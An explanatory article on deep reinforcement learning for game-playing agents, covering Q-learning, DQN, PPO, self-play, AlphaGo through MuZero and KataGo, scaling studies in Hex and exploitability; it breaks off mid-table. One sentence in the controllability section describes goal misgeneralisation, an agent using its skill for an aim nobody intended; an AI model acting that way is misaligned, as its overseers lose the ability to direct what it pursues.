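# Deep reinforcement learning in game-playing agents: generalisation, robustness and controllability

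## Basic concepts of deep reinforcement learning and self-play

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program, called the agent, gets no examples of correct play. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Games suit this method because a computer can play millions of them quickly and the rules determine who won.

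By the mid-1990s, a neural network could play backgammon nearly as well as the best humans, but few similar results followed for years. According to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), most people thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games until 2013, when an agent learned to play Atari video games from pixels. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Agents trained in related ways have since matched or surpassed the best human players in chess, Stratego, StarCraft II and Dota 2. These results don't establish whether the agents' skill carries over to new situations, how the agents fail, or how far people can direct them.

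### States, actions, rewards and values

Take a game on a row of five squares. The agent starts on square 1 and a coin lies on square 5. On each turn the agent steps left or right (a step left from square 1 leaves it where it is), and the game ends when it reaches the coin.

The *state* is the information that determines what can happen next, here the number of the agent's square. The *actions* are left and right. The *reward* is 1 for the step that reaches the coin and 0 for every other step. Researchers usually add *discounting* to make a quick win worth more than a slow one. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma) slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a coin one step away is worth 1, a coin two steps away 0.9 and a coin three steps away 0.81. The *return* is the discounted sum of all future rewards, and the agent's task is to maximise it on average.

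A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always step right" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin on every square". A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. For "always step right", the values of squares 1 to 4 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The coin-tossing policy has lower values on every square because it wastes steps.

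It is often more convenient to have a value for each action. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then playing as well as possible. On square 3, stepping right has the value 0.9. Stepping left leads to square 2, three steps from the coin, so its value is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. An agent that knew all these numbers could play perfectly by choosing the action with the higher value each time, without looking ahead.

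### Q-learning, one step at a time

The agent has to estimate these numbers from play. Q-learning does it with a table that has one entry for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects the entry for the action just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and "max" picks the highest entry for s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the *target*, and the learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the old entry moves towards it.

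Suppose every entry starts at 0 and α is 0.5. In the first game, the agent wanders until it happens to step right from square 4 onto the coin. The game is over, so the target is the reward of 1, and the entry for "right on square 4" rises from 0 to 0.5. In the second game, the agent steps right from square 3 to square 4. It gets no reward, but the best entry for square 4 is now 0.5, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the entry for "right on square 3" rises from 0 to 0.225. Over successive games, the estimates spread back from the coin towards the start.

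The agent also needs to try actions that look bad, or it may never find the coin. A common method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε (epsilon). These random actions do not distort the estimates, because the target always uses the best next action, whatever the agent does next. Researchers call this *off-policy* learning, and it lets Q-learning also learn from old games played by a worse version of the agent.

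### From the table to the deep Q-network

The table for the coin game has eight entries. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) estimates that backgammon has more than 10^20 positions. A computer that updated a million entries a second would need about three million years to visit each position once. The bigger problem is that a table treats every state separately, so experience with one position teaches the agent nothing about another that differs by a single piece, and in a large game nearly every position is new.

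The remedy is to replace the table with a function that gives similar answers for similar states. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) used a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images, and called it a deep Q-network (DQN). The network took the last four screen images as input, because a single image does not show which way a ball is moving. Each image was converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The network's output was an estimated Q-value for each of the game's 4 to 18 joystick actions. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the Q-learning target.

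Earlier attempts at this combination had often failed, with estimates that grew without bound. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) attributes the instability to a "deadly triad": approximating the values, building estimates on other estimates, and learning off-policy. The DQN has all three, but two techniques kept it stable enough to work.

The first was a *replay memory*, which held the agent's latest million frames of experience. Mnih and colleagues trained the network on small random samples from this memory. Successive frames of a game are poor training data because they look almost alike. The agent's current behaviour also affects what it sees next. If moving left looks like the best action, it collects mostly scenes from the left of the screen. Sampling randomly from a long stretch of play reduces both problems and lets the network use each experience many times.

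DeepMind introduced the second device, the *target network*, in the 2015 version published in *Nature* as "Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning". Raising the value of square 3 in a network, unlike in a table, may also raise the value of square 4. That raises the target for square 3, and the cycle can push both values higher and higher. The 2015 agent therefore computed its targets from a frozen copy of the network. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021), a reimplementation, lists the interval between refreshes of this copy as 10,000 steps.

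The 2013 agent beat earlier learning methods on six of seven Atari games. It used the same network design and nearly identical settings for every game, but was trained separately on each. The table gives its average scores. In the last column, 0% is random play and 100% is the human expert, a scale that DeepMind adopted in 2015.

| Game | Random play | Human expert | DQN (2013) | DQN on the human scale |
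|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

The agent's results varied enormously between games. Mnih and colleagues attributed the weak results to the need for long-term strategy in those games. They also trained the agent on simplified rewards, counting every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, so it could not tell a large gain from a small one.

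The *Nature* version covered 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that the agent beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of them and passed 75% of a professional player's level on more than half. The agent performed much worse with its replay memory switched off. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball bounced around behind the wall.

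In this line of work, "human level" refers to a baseline set by people with roughly two hours of play per game. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that later agents average more than 100 times that baseline, but that a large gap to the human world records remained.

### Policy gradients and PPO

Q-learning gets its policy indirectly, by comparing values. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy itself. The network outputs a probability for each action, the agent plays for a while, and training then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the rest. The usual estimate of the direction in which to change the weights θ is the average, over the steps played, of

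∇θ log πθ(a | s) × Â

The first factor is the change in the weights that would make action *a* more likely in state *s*. The second, Â, is the *advantage*, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent's average result from that state.

Computing an advantage requires an estimate of the expected return, so most systems train a value function alongside the policy. This is *actor-critic* learning, with the policy as actor and the value function as critic. Suppose the critic's current estimates in the coin game are 0.6 for square 3 and 0.8 for square 4, and the agent steps right from 3 to 4. The simplest estimate of the advantage is the reward plus the discounted value of the new square minus the value of the old one, or 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.12. This is positive, so training makes the agent more likely to step right from square 3.

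How much more likely is a delicate matter. The data come from the old policy and say little about a very different one, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated training on the same batch often led to destructively large changes. Their method, PPO, limits the change. Let ρ be the new probability of the action divided by the old one. For each step PPO maximises

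min( ρ Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two bounds and ε is typically 0.2 (this ε has nothing to do with the random actions in Q-learning).

Suppose the old policy stepped right on square 3 with probability 0.5, and an update has raised that to 0.7, so ρ is 1.4. With the advantage of 0.12, the unclipped term is 1.4 × 0.12 = 0.168 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.12 = 0.144. PPO uses the smaller term, so raising the probability beyond 0.6 does not increase the objective any further. Now suppose the advantage had been −0.12 and the probability had still risen to 0.7 as a side effect of other updates. The unclipped term is then −0.168 and the clipped term is −0.144. The smaller is now the unclipped term, so training pushes the probability back down. The clip therefore limits how much a change in probability can raise the objective, but not how much it can lower it.

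Schulman and colleagues tested the idea by ablation, which means removing a component and measuring the effect. They ran each variant 21 times across seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 gave an average of 0.82. Removing any limit gave −0.39, worse than random play, because of a very low score on one task. The best variant that penalised large changes instead of clipping them reached 0.74, so the results support having some limit much more strongly than they support clipping in particular. Across 49 Atari games, PPO learned fastest in 30, but ACER, a more complicated algorithm, performed best at the end of training in 28. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes PPO as one of the most popular algorithms of its type, and its simplicity probably contributed as much to that popularity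 as its scores did.

### Self-play and TD-Gammon

In *self-play*, an agent learns a two-player game by playing against a current or earlier copy of itself. The opponent therefore improves as the agent does, and the agent doesn't need examples of expert games.

Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, developed in the early 1990s, learned backgammon by playing against itself. Its network took a position and estimated the probability of each outcome of the game. The program chose moves for both sides by scoring every position it could legally reach and taking the best. After each move, the training rule shifted the previous estimate towards the new one, and at the end of the game it shifted the estimate towards the actual result. The network's weights started out random, and early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. Within a few thousand games the network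 had learned elementary tactics, and after 200,000 it matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games.

Stronger versions of TD-Gammon also received hand-designed features of the position as input, so the program that played the masters was not purely self-taught. In 1991 it lost 13 points over 51 games against top players. A later version lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. For three decades experts had played certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting, but the move nearly vanished from tournaments because TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a quieter one. The program still made technical errors in simple endgames that human players could work out by calculation.

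Tesauro credited much of his program's success at backgammon to the dice, which push the game into varied positions whatever the players intend. He warned that in a game without chance, a self-playing program may explore only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works well against itself. Researchers had already seen this happen in checkers and Go. Attempts to repeat his success with chess and Go went less well, and Mnih and colleagues recount that many concluded backgammon was a special case.

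Self-play also makes progress hard to measure, because an agent that plays only its equal wins half its games however good it gets. Developers therefore play different versions against each other, or against outside opponents, and summarise the results as *Elo ratings*, which come from chess. In the common formula, the stronger player's expected score depends only on their rating lead D and equals 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a draw counted as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.316) = 0.76, or 76 wins in 100 games if there are no draws. The conversion table in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, lists the same figure.

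Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, notes that results from 53,305 chess tournaments did not follow FIDE's table. A more basic problem is that Elo gives each player one number and so ranks everyone on a single scale. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, point out that Elo scores presuppose a strongly additive structure. If A is rated 200 points above B, and B 200 above C, then A must beat C about 91% of the time. Three players who always throw rock, paper and scissors respectively would all get the same rating, which predicts even matches, although the winner of each match is certain. A high Elo rating thus describes results against a particular pool of opponents, and a new opponent with an unusual style may do far better than the ratings predict.

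### Generalisation, robustness and controllability

*Generalisation* means performing well in situations not met in training. The Atari scores are poor evidence of it. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that research on Atari tests agents on exactly the game they trained on, and that such agents often fail after slight changes. The 2013 experiments included a weak check, making 5% of the agent's test moves random, which was enough to disrupt a memorised sequence of moves. Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, provides a better check. Agents normally train on 200 levels and then face levels from the game's full range. The generalisation gap is the drop in score from the training levels to the full range. Researchers need to consider it alongside the scores themselves, because an agent that plays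 at random everywhere has a gap of zero.

*Robustness* means avoiding serious failure even when an opponent or situation is chosen to cause it. Kirk and colleagues treat this worst-case problem as one part of generalisation, but average performance can fail to reveal it. For example, an agent that does well on 9,999 out of 10,000 new levels generalises very well on average, but loses every time if an adversary picks the one level it fails on.

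An agent can also be robust without generalising or being controllable. A program that plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each is perfectly robust, since no opponent can gain against it on average. This strategy is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. The program's exploitability, the most an opponent can win from it on average, is therefore zero. If a win with rock scores two points instead of one, an opponent who always plays rock wins two points a third of the time and loses one point a third of the time, gaining an average of a third of a point per round. The program has not generalised to this small rule change, and it has no input through which anyone could tell it to play differently.

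*Controllability* is the degree to which people can set, change or stop what an agent does. Schulman and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run towards a target that moved to a new place every 200 time steps, or sooner if the robot reached it. The robot turns to follow the target, so whoever places the target decides where the robot goes. Running while being pelted with cubes was a separate task with its own training, so the robot's ability to follow a target doesn't show that it would stay upright when hit. The 2013 Atari agents were trained only to increase the game score, and changing that aim would have meant training them again. Even an agent that keeps its skill in new situations may use it for an aim nobody intended, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

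Evidence on generalisation, robustness and controllability comes from different kinds of work. Researchers have proved mathematically when self-play should lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the proofs rest on assumptions that large networks rarely meet. Training runs and matches against people measure an agent's strength, but only against the opponents it faced. Other studies examine game records and the networks themselves to find out what agents have learned. The hardest tests of robustness use opponents trained to find an agent's weaknesses, and the hardest tests of generalisation use unseen levels. Evidence on controllability comes from experiments on learned goals and on steering or interrupting agents, and from case reports of agents that scored well in ways their designers never wanted.

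## Training runs in board games with search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever occupies and surrounds more points wins. Go has no hidden information or chance, so in principle a computer could find the best move by searching every possible continuation. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) puts a typical game at about 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, which gives a tree of roughly 10^360 positions.

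AlphaGo used two networks to make this tree manageable. A policy network proposed plausible moves, so the search could ignore most of the 250. A value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, so the search could stop long before the end of the game. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, describes AlphaGo as simple in that it combined existing methods, at very large scale and with careful engineering.

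### AlphaGo's training pipeline

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a 13-layer convolutional network to predict strong human players' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted 57% of moves correctly in positions it had not trained on, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. The team also trained a much simpler policy that predicted 24% of moves correctly but took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds.

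The next stage of training used self-play with a policy gradient. A copy of the imitation network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training made every move it had played more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. Drawing opponents from a pool kept the network from adapting too closely to its latest version. The improved network won more than 80% of games against the imitation network. Without any lookahead, it won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of games against Pachi.

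The last stage produced the value network. The first attempt trained it on complete human games and failed to generalise, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share a result, so the network could memorise results instead of learning to judge positions. Silver and colleagues then generated 30 million self-play games and took just one position from each. This gave an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. However, the new positions came from games by the same player, so the small gap doesn't show how well the network judged positions that this player would never reach.

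For matches, the team combined the networks with a tree search. The imitation network proposed the moves, although the self-play network was the stronger player. The team's explanation was that humans choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. To evaluate a new position, the search averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a *rollout*, a quick game played to the end by the crude policy. The version that used both estimates won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one.

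On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A version spread over 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs won 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move

Monte Carlo tree search was already the standard method in Go programs. It grows a tree of positions from the current one, the *root*. Each simulation starts at the root and follows moves down until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds this position, evaluates it, and passes the evaluation back up the path, updating the average value and visit count of every move on it. When the time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

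The method depends on which move each simulation follows. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the complete formula for KataGo, an open-source program built on AlphaGo's successors. In each position, the search follows the move *a* with the highest

V(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

V(a) is the average evaluation of the positions reached so far through move a. P(a) is the probability that the policy network gives the move, N(a) is the number of visits to the move, and N is the number of visits to all moves from this position. The constant c is 1.1. The second part of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves that have a high probability and few visits, and shrinks as the search visits them more.

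Suppose there are three legal moves and the search has made 16 visits. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.22 | −0.08 |

The bonus for B, for example, is 1.1 × 0.3 × 4 / (1 + 3) = 0.33. B has the highest total, so the next simulation follows it. If the new position gets an evaluation of 0.40, B's average rises to 0.25, and the fourth visit makes its bonus smaller. The search applies the same formula from the opponent's side on the opponent's turns.

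If the averages then stayed at 0.10, 0.25 and −0.30, a search of 800 simulations would make about 113 visits to A, 682 to B and 5 to C. B would receive 85% of the visits, even though the network assigned A a probability of 60%.

### AlphaGo Zero and learning from the search

AlphaGo's networks learned without the search, which joined them only for play. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, put the search inside the training loop. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and no rollouts. A single network took the board and its recent history as input and produced both the move probabilities and the value. Training repeated four steps:

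1. The program plays games against itself and runs a search of 1,600 simulations before every move.
2. For every position, it stores the share of visits that each move received (π) and the final result for the player to move (z, which is +1 or −1).
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities p come closer to π and its value v comes closer to z.
4. The updated network guides the searches in the next games.

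The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. If the network gives a position the value 0.1 and the player to move goes on to win, this term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second term measures the mismatch between the network's probabilities and the search's visit shares. In the example with moves A, B and C, it is about 1.11, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.44 if the two matched exactly. The last term keeps the weights θ small, and its c is a different constant from the one in the search.

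The search can improve on the network that guides it because it looks ahead. The network evaluates the current position in one pass. The search also evaluates hundreds of later positions, and it uses the exact result when a line of play reaches the end of the game. The network is then trained to predict in one pass what the search found with 1,600 simulations, and the next search starts from this improved network.

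This is a richer training signal than a plain policy gradient, which raises the probability of all the winner's moves, including the blunders. Dwarkesh Patel makes this point in his introduction to *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), an interview with Eric Jang, an AI researcher who rebuilt the program. Patel overstates the benefit when he writes that the search suggests a "strictly better" action at every move. Silver and colleagues claim only that the search probabilities usually select much stronger moves than the network alone. If the value estimates are wrong in the same direction throughout a branch, averaging them doesn't help. The game result will correct the mistake only if the opponent, a copy of the same program, exploits it.

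During self-play, a program has to try moves that its network undervalues. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, therefore added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the root of the search tree. KataGo does the same, using a mixture of 75% network probabilities and 25% noise.

AlphaGo Zero's first run started from random play and took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's TPU chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting version won by 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had the same basic algorithm but also used human games and hand-designed features.

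Training without human games explains only part of AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo Lee. Silver and colleagues compared network designs on a fixed set of games. A newer type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. They also trained a network of the new design on human moves. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

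Even after 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network depended heavily on search. Its Elo rating was 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. According to the Elo formula, a player that far ahead would lose only about five games in a million, but nobody played enough games to test this. The ratings came from a tournament between AlphaGo versions and a few older programs, and they predicted results well within that pool. The gap between AlphaGo Zero and Master implied a score of 87% for AlphaGo Zero, close to the actual 89%.

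### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied nearly the same loop to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. The value output of their program, AlphaZero, predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi can end in draws. AlphaZero also dropped the rotated and mirrored positions that AlphaGo Zero had used as extra training data. It always used the latest network for self-play, whereas AlphaGo Zero had adopted a new network only after it beat the current best by a set margin. All three games used the same settings except for the amount of exploration noise.

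The self-play games ran on 5,000 TPUs, with 800 simulations per move, and 64 newer TPUs trained the networks. The trained programs then played 100-game matches.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Match opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero (3-day run) |
| Games won | 28 | 90 | 60 |
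| Games drawn | 72 | 2 | none |
| Games lost | 0 | 8 | 40 |

The champion programs Stockfish and Elmo evaluated positions using hand-designed features and searched far more positions than AlphaZero. Stockfish examined 70 million a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000. Both champion programs used *alpha-beta search*, which assumes the best reply at every level, so a single badly wrong evaluation can decide the choice of move. AlphaZero averages evaluations instead, which tends to cancel out such errors. Silver and colleagues suggested that this is why a neural network worked so well with Monte Carlo tree search, even though earlier chess programs with that kind of search had been weak.

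The match against Stockfish compared two complete systems under one set of conditions. AlphaZero ran on 4 TPUs, and Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with 1 gigabyte of memory for storing positions. Each had exactly one minute per move, so neither could save time for harder moves. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) describes the Go and shogi results as greater achievements than the chess score.

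AlphaZero also won more games than it lost in matches starting from each of the 12 most popular human openings, so its success is unlikely to have depended on a single opening. These results are weaker evidence of generalisation, because AlphaZero had played each of these openings often in training.

Plaat concludes that AlphaZero was the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network from scratch for each game, and none of these networks is itself general. The chess network's policy output covers 4,672 possible chess moves on an 8-by-8 board, so it cannot represent a move in Go. Programmers must also supply the search with the exact rules of each game.

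### What MuZero learns in place of the rules

To look three moves ahead, AlphaZero applies the rules of the game three times. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, searches with a learned substitute that has three parts:

- The *representation function* turns the observation, such as a Go board or a series of Atari screens, into a set of numbers called the hidden state.
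- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the expected reward and the next hidden state.
- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, like AlphaZero's network.

The search can then follow a line of moves from one hidden state to the next without a simulator. For training, MuZero takes a moment from a recorded game and the five actions that followed. It gets the observation from the first moment only, and applies the dynamics function once for each action. The loss adds up the errors over the starting point and the five steps:

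l = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

MuZero's reward target is the reward the agent received, and its policy target comes from the search it ran at that point in the game. In board games, the value target is the final result. In Atari, it is the reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the reward after that, much like the targets in Q-learning.

The hidden state only has to lead to correct predictions. The loss does not require it to depict the board or the screen, so the network can leave out details that make no difference to play. As a result, people cannot simply look at the hidden state to see which position the search is evaluating.

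MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of the human baseline, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent. It beat R2D2 in 42 of the games.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested whether MuZero's learned model still worked in longer searches than those used in training. In Go, MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. With searches of up to 10 seconds, about 100 times longer, it still played as well as AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. In Atari, longer searches helped much less, and the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. The team suggested that the model was less accurate in Atari.

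An experiment on Ms. Pac-Man gives direct evidence that the search helps the network learn. The researchers replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search. The agent learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score.

The method has also been used outside games. According to Dean, MuZero's approach improved video compression at YouTube by about 4%, and versions of AlphaGo's method adapted to particular problems brought gains of 5–30% in areas such as chip layout and sorting routines. In *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), DeepMind's chief executive presents AlphaGo as the sign that such techniques were ready for scientific problems. As with AlphaZero's move from Go to chess, the training method carried over, but developers still had to adapt it and train a new system for each problem.

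### How KataGo cut the cost

AlphaZero's main Go run used about 41 TPU-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication, used 2,000 GPUs for two weeks, or about 74 GPU-years. Wu trained KataGo on at most 28 GPUs for 19 days, a total of 1.4 GPU-years and 4.2 million games. KataGo then won 60–64% of its games in three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo.

To find out which components shortened training, Wu removed them one at a time, trained each reduced version for about two days, and estimated how much longer the full training run would have taken without the missing component.

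| Component | What it does | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | The network also predicts who will own each point and by how much the game will be won | 1.65× |
| Global pooling | Every part of the network can use information from the whole board | 1.60× |
| Go-specific knowledge | The input marks features such as stones that are open to certain forced captures | 1.55× |
| Mixed search lengths | Only some moves get a long search | 1.37× |
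| Opponent's reply | The network also predicts the next move by the other side | 1.30× |
| Forced exploration | The search tries unlikely moves a minimum number of times, then removes the excess visits from the training target | 1.25× |

The ownership targets address a weakness of learning from results alone. A game of Go produces one win or loss after hundreds of moves, so if a player loses because of a misjudged corner, the result doesn't show which corner it was. The ownership prediction shows exactly where on the board the error was.

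Varying the search length between moves resolves a conflict in training the network's two outputs. The value output learns best from many games, which favours short searches. The policy output needs long searches, because a short search produces nearly the same policy as the network alone. KataGo ran a long search on a quarter of its moves and used only those positions for training. The limit was initially 600 simulations for long searches and 100 for the rest.

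The six factors multiply to about 9, well short of the roughly fiftyfold saving over ELF. Wu suspected that the short test runs understated the benefits, and that differences in hardware and implementation explained some of the rest, but lacked the resources to repeat ELF's run to check.

A single KataGo network also learned to play Go under different rules and on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, whereas most replications of AlphaZero could handle only one board size and one set of rules. Because the network practised these variants in training, its ability to play them doesn't show that it could cope with an unfamiliar one.

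The cost has continued to fall. Jang says that a project that took DeepMind a team of researchers and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing, thanks partly to AI coding tools. Developers have also used cheaper training to build stronger programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's later networks took over 15,000 GPU-days to train, compared with 513 for the original.

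### Training and search compute in Hex

The evidence from Go, chess and shogi rests on few training runs. DeepMind's papers describe two main runs of AlphaGo Zero and one AlphaZero network for each game, and KataGo's main result comes from a single run. ELF and the volunteer project Leela Zero show that other teams could make the method work, but they do not show how much results vary when one team repeats a run. In Go, the strongest opponents were programs with the same kind of search and similar training, so they may have the same weaknesses as the programs they were testing.

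Hex is small enough for a more systematic study. Two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, using about 500 GPU-hours in total. The program MoHex can play perfectly on these boards, so Jones could measure how far each agent was from perfect play.

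Between random and perfect play, the best agents gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9-by-9 board needed more than 100,000 times as much as a 3-by-3 board. Progress was smooth, and the relation between compute and strength on small boards predicted results on larger ones, although each agent played only on the board size it had trained on.

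Jones then varied the size of the search at match time. On the 9-by-9 board, an agent trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search compute to play equally well. Because training is done once and search is repeated at every move, extra training makes sense for an agent that will play many games. Jones was surprised that the two factors were so close, and suggested that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

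The exchange rate between training and search applies to average strength against other agents of the same kind, so training may not be able to replace search in positions it rarely covered.

The best agents matched MoHex's perfect play over 128 games, but they could still have weaknesses that a different opponent would find. In a lost position, every move loses against correct play, so perfect play does not favour the reply that is hardest to answer.

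Neumann and Gros (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that strength in two other small games, Connect Four and Pentago, also rose predictably with compute and network size. If the same relation held in Go, chess and shogi, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero would have been stronger for the same training time with networks up to 100 times larger. Neumann and Gros caution that the large games may follow a different relation. A smaller network also has an advantage in timed matches, because it can evaluate more positions per move.

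## Theory of self-play and its use in hidden-information games

AlphaZero trained against its own latest network and kept getting stronger, but the method does not guarantee improvement. A new copy that beats its predecessor may lose to an older copy, and in hidden-information games, training can cycle indefinitely. Game theory explains when this happens and offers remedies, although most are hard to apply when the strategy is a large neural network.

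### Equilibrium and exploitability

A two-player game is *zero-sum* if whatever one player gains, the other loses. Go, chess and rock-paper-scissors are zero-sum if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. In game theory, a *strategy* is a policy for the whole game. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees an average result no worse than the *value* of the game, whatever the opponent does. The value is the average result between two perfect players.

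Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that protection. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, calculate it by letting the best possible opponent take each side in half the games:

expl(π) = [ max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ] / 2

J is the first player's average score, and π₁ and π₂ are the agent's strategies as first and second player. The "max" is over everything an opponent could do as first player, and the "min" is over everything they could do as second player.

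In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who throws paper wins every game against an agent that always throws rock, whichever side it plays. The two terms are therefore 1 and −1, and the exploitability is 1, the highest possible. If the agent throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper is still the best reply, but it wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25. The exploitability is 0 only when the agent throws all three with equal probability.

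In Go or chess, a perfect player can choose the same move every time a position comes up. In games with hidden information, a good player usually has to randomise, because opponents can infer what it knows from predictable play. This is a problem for methods like Q-learning, which end up with a single best action in each situation. Rudolph and colleagues point out that some algorithms of this type cannot represent a random strategy.

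### Rock-paper-scissors, round by round

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case of *non-transitivity*, because paper beats rock and scissors beat paper, yet rock beats scissors. If an agent starts with rock and each new copy learns the best response to the previous one, the copies play paper, scissors, rock and so on forever. Each copy beats its predecessor in every game, but the exploitability never falls below 1.

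In *fictitious play*, which dates from 1951, each new copy instead learns the best response to the average of all earlier copies. When two responses are equally good, the agent in the table picks the throw it has used least.

| Round | Response to the latest copy | Response to the average | Rock, paper and scissors so far (fictitious play) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
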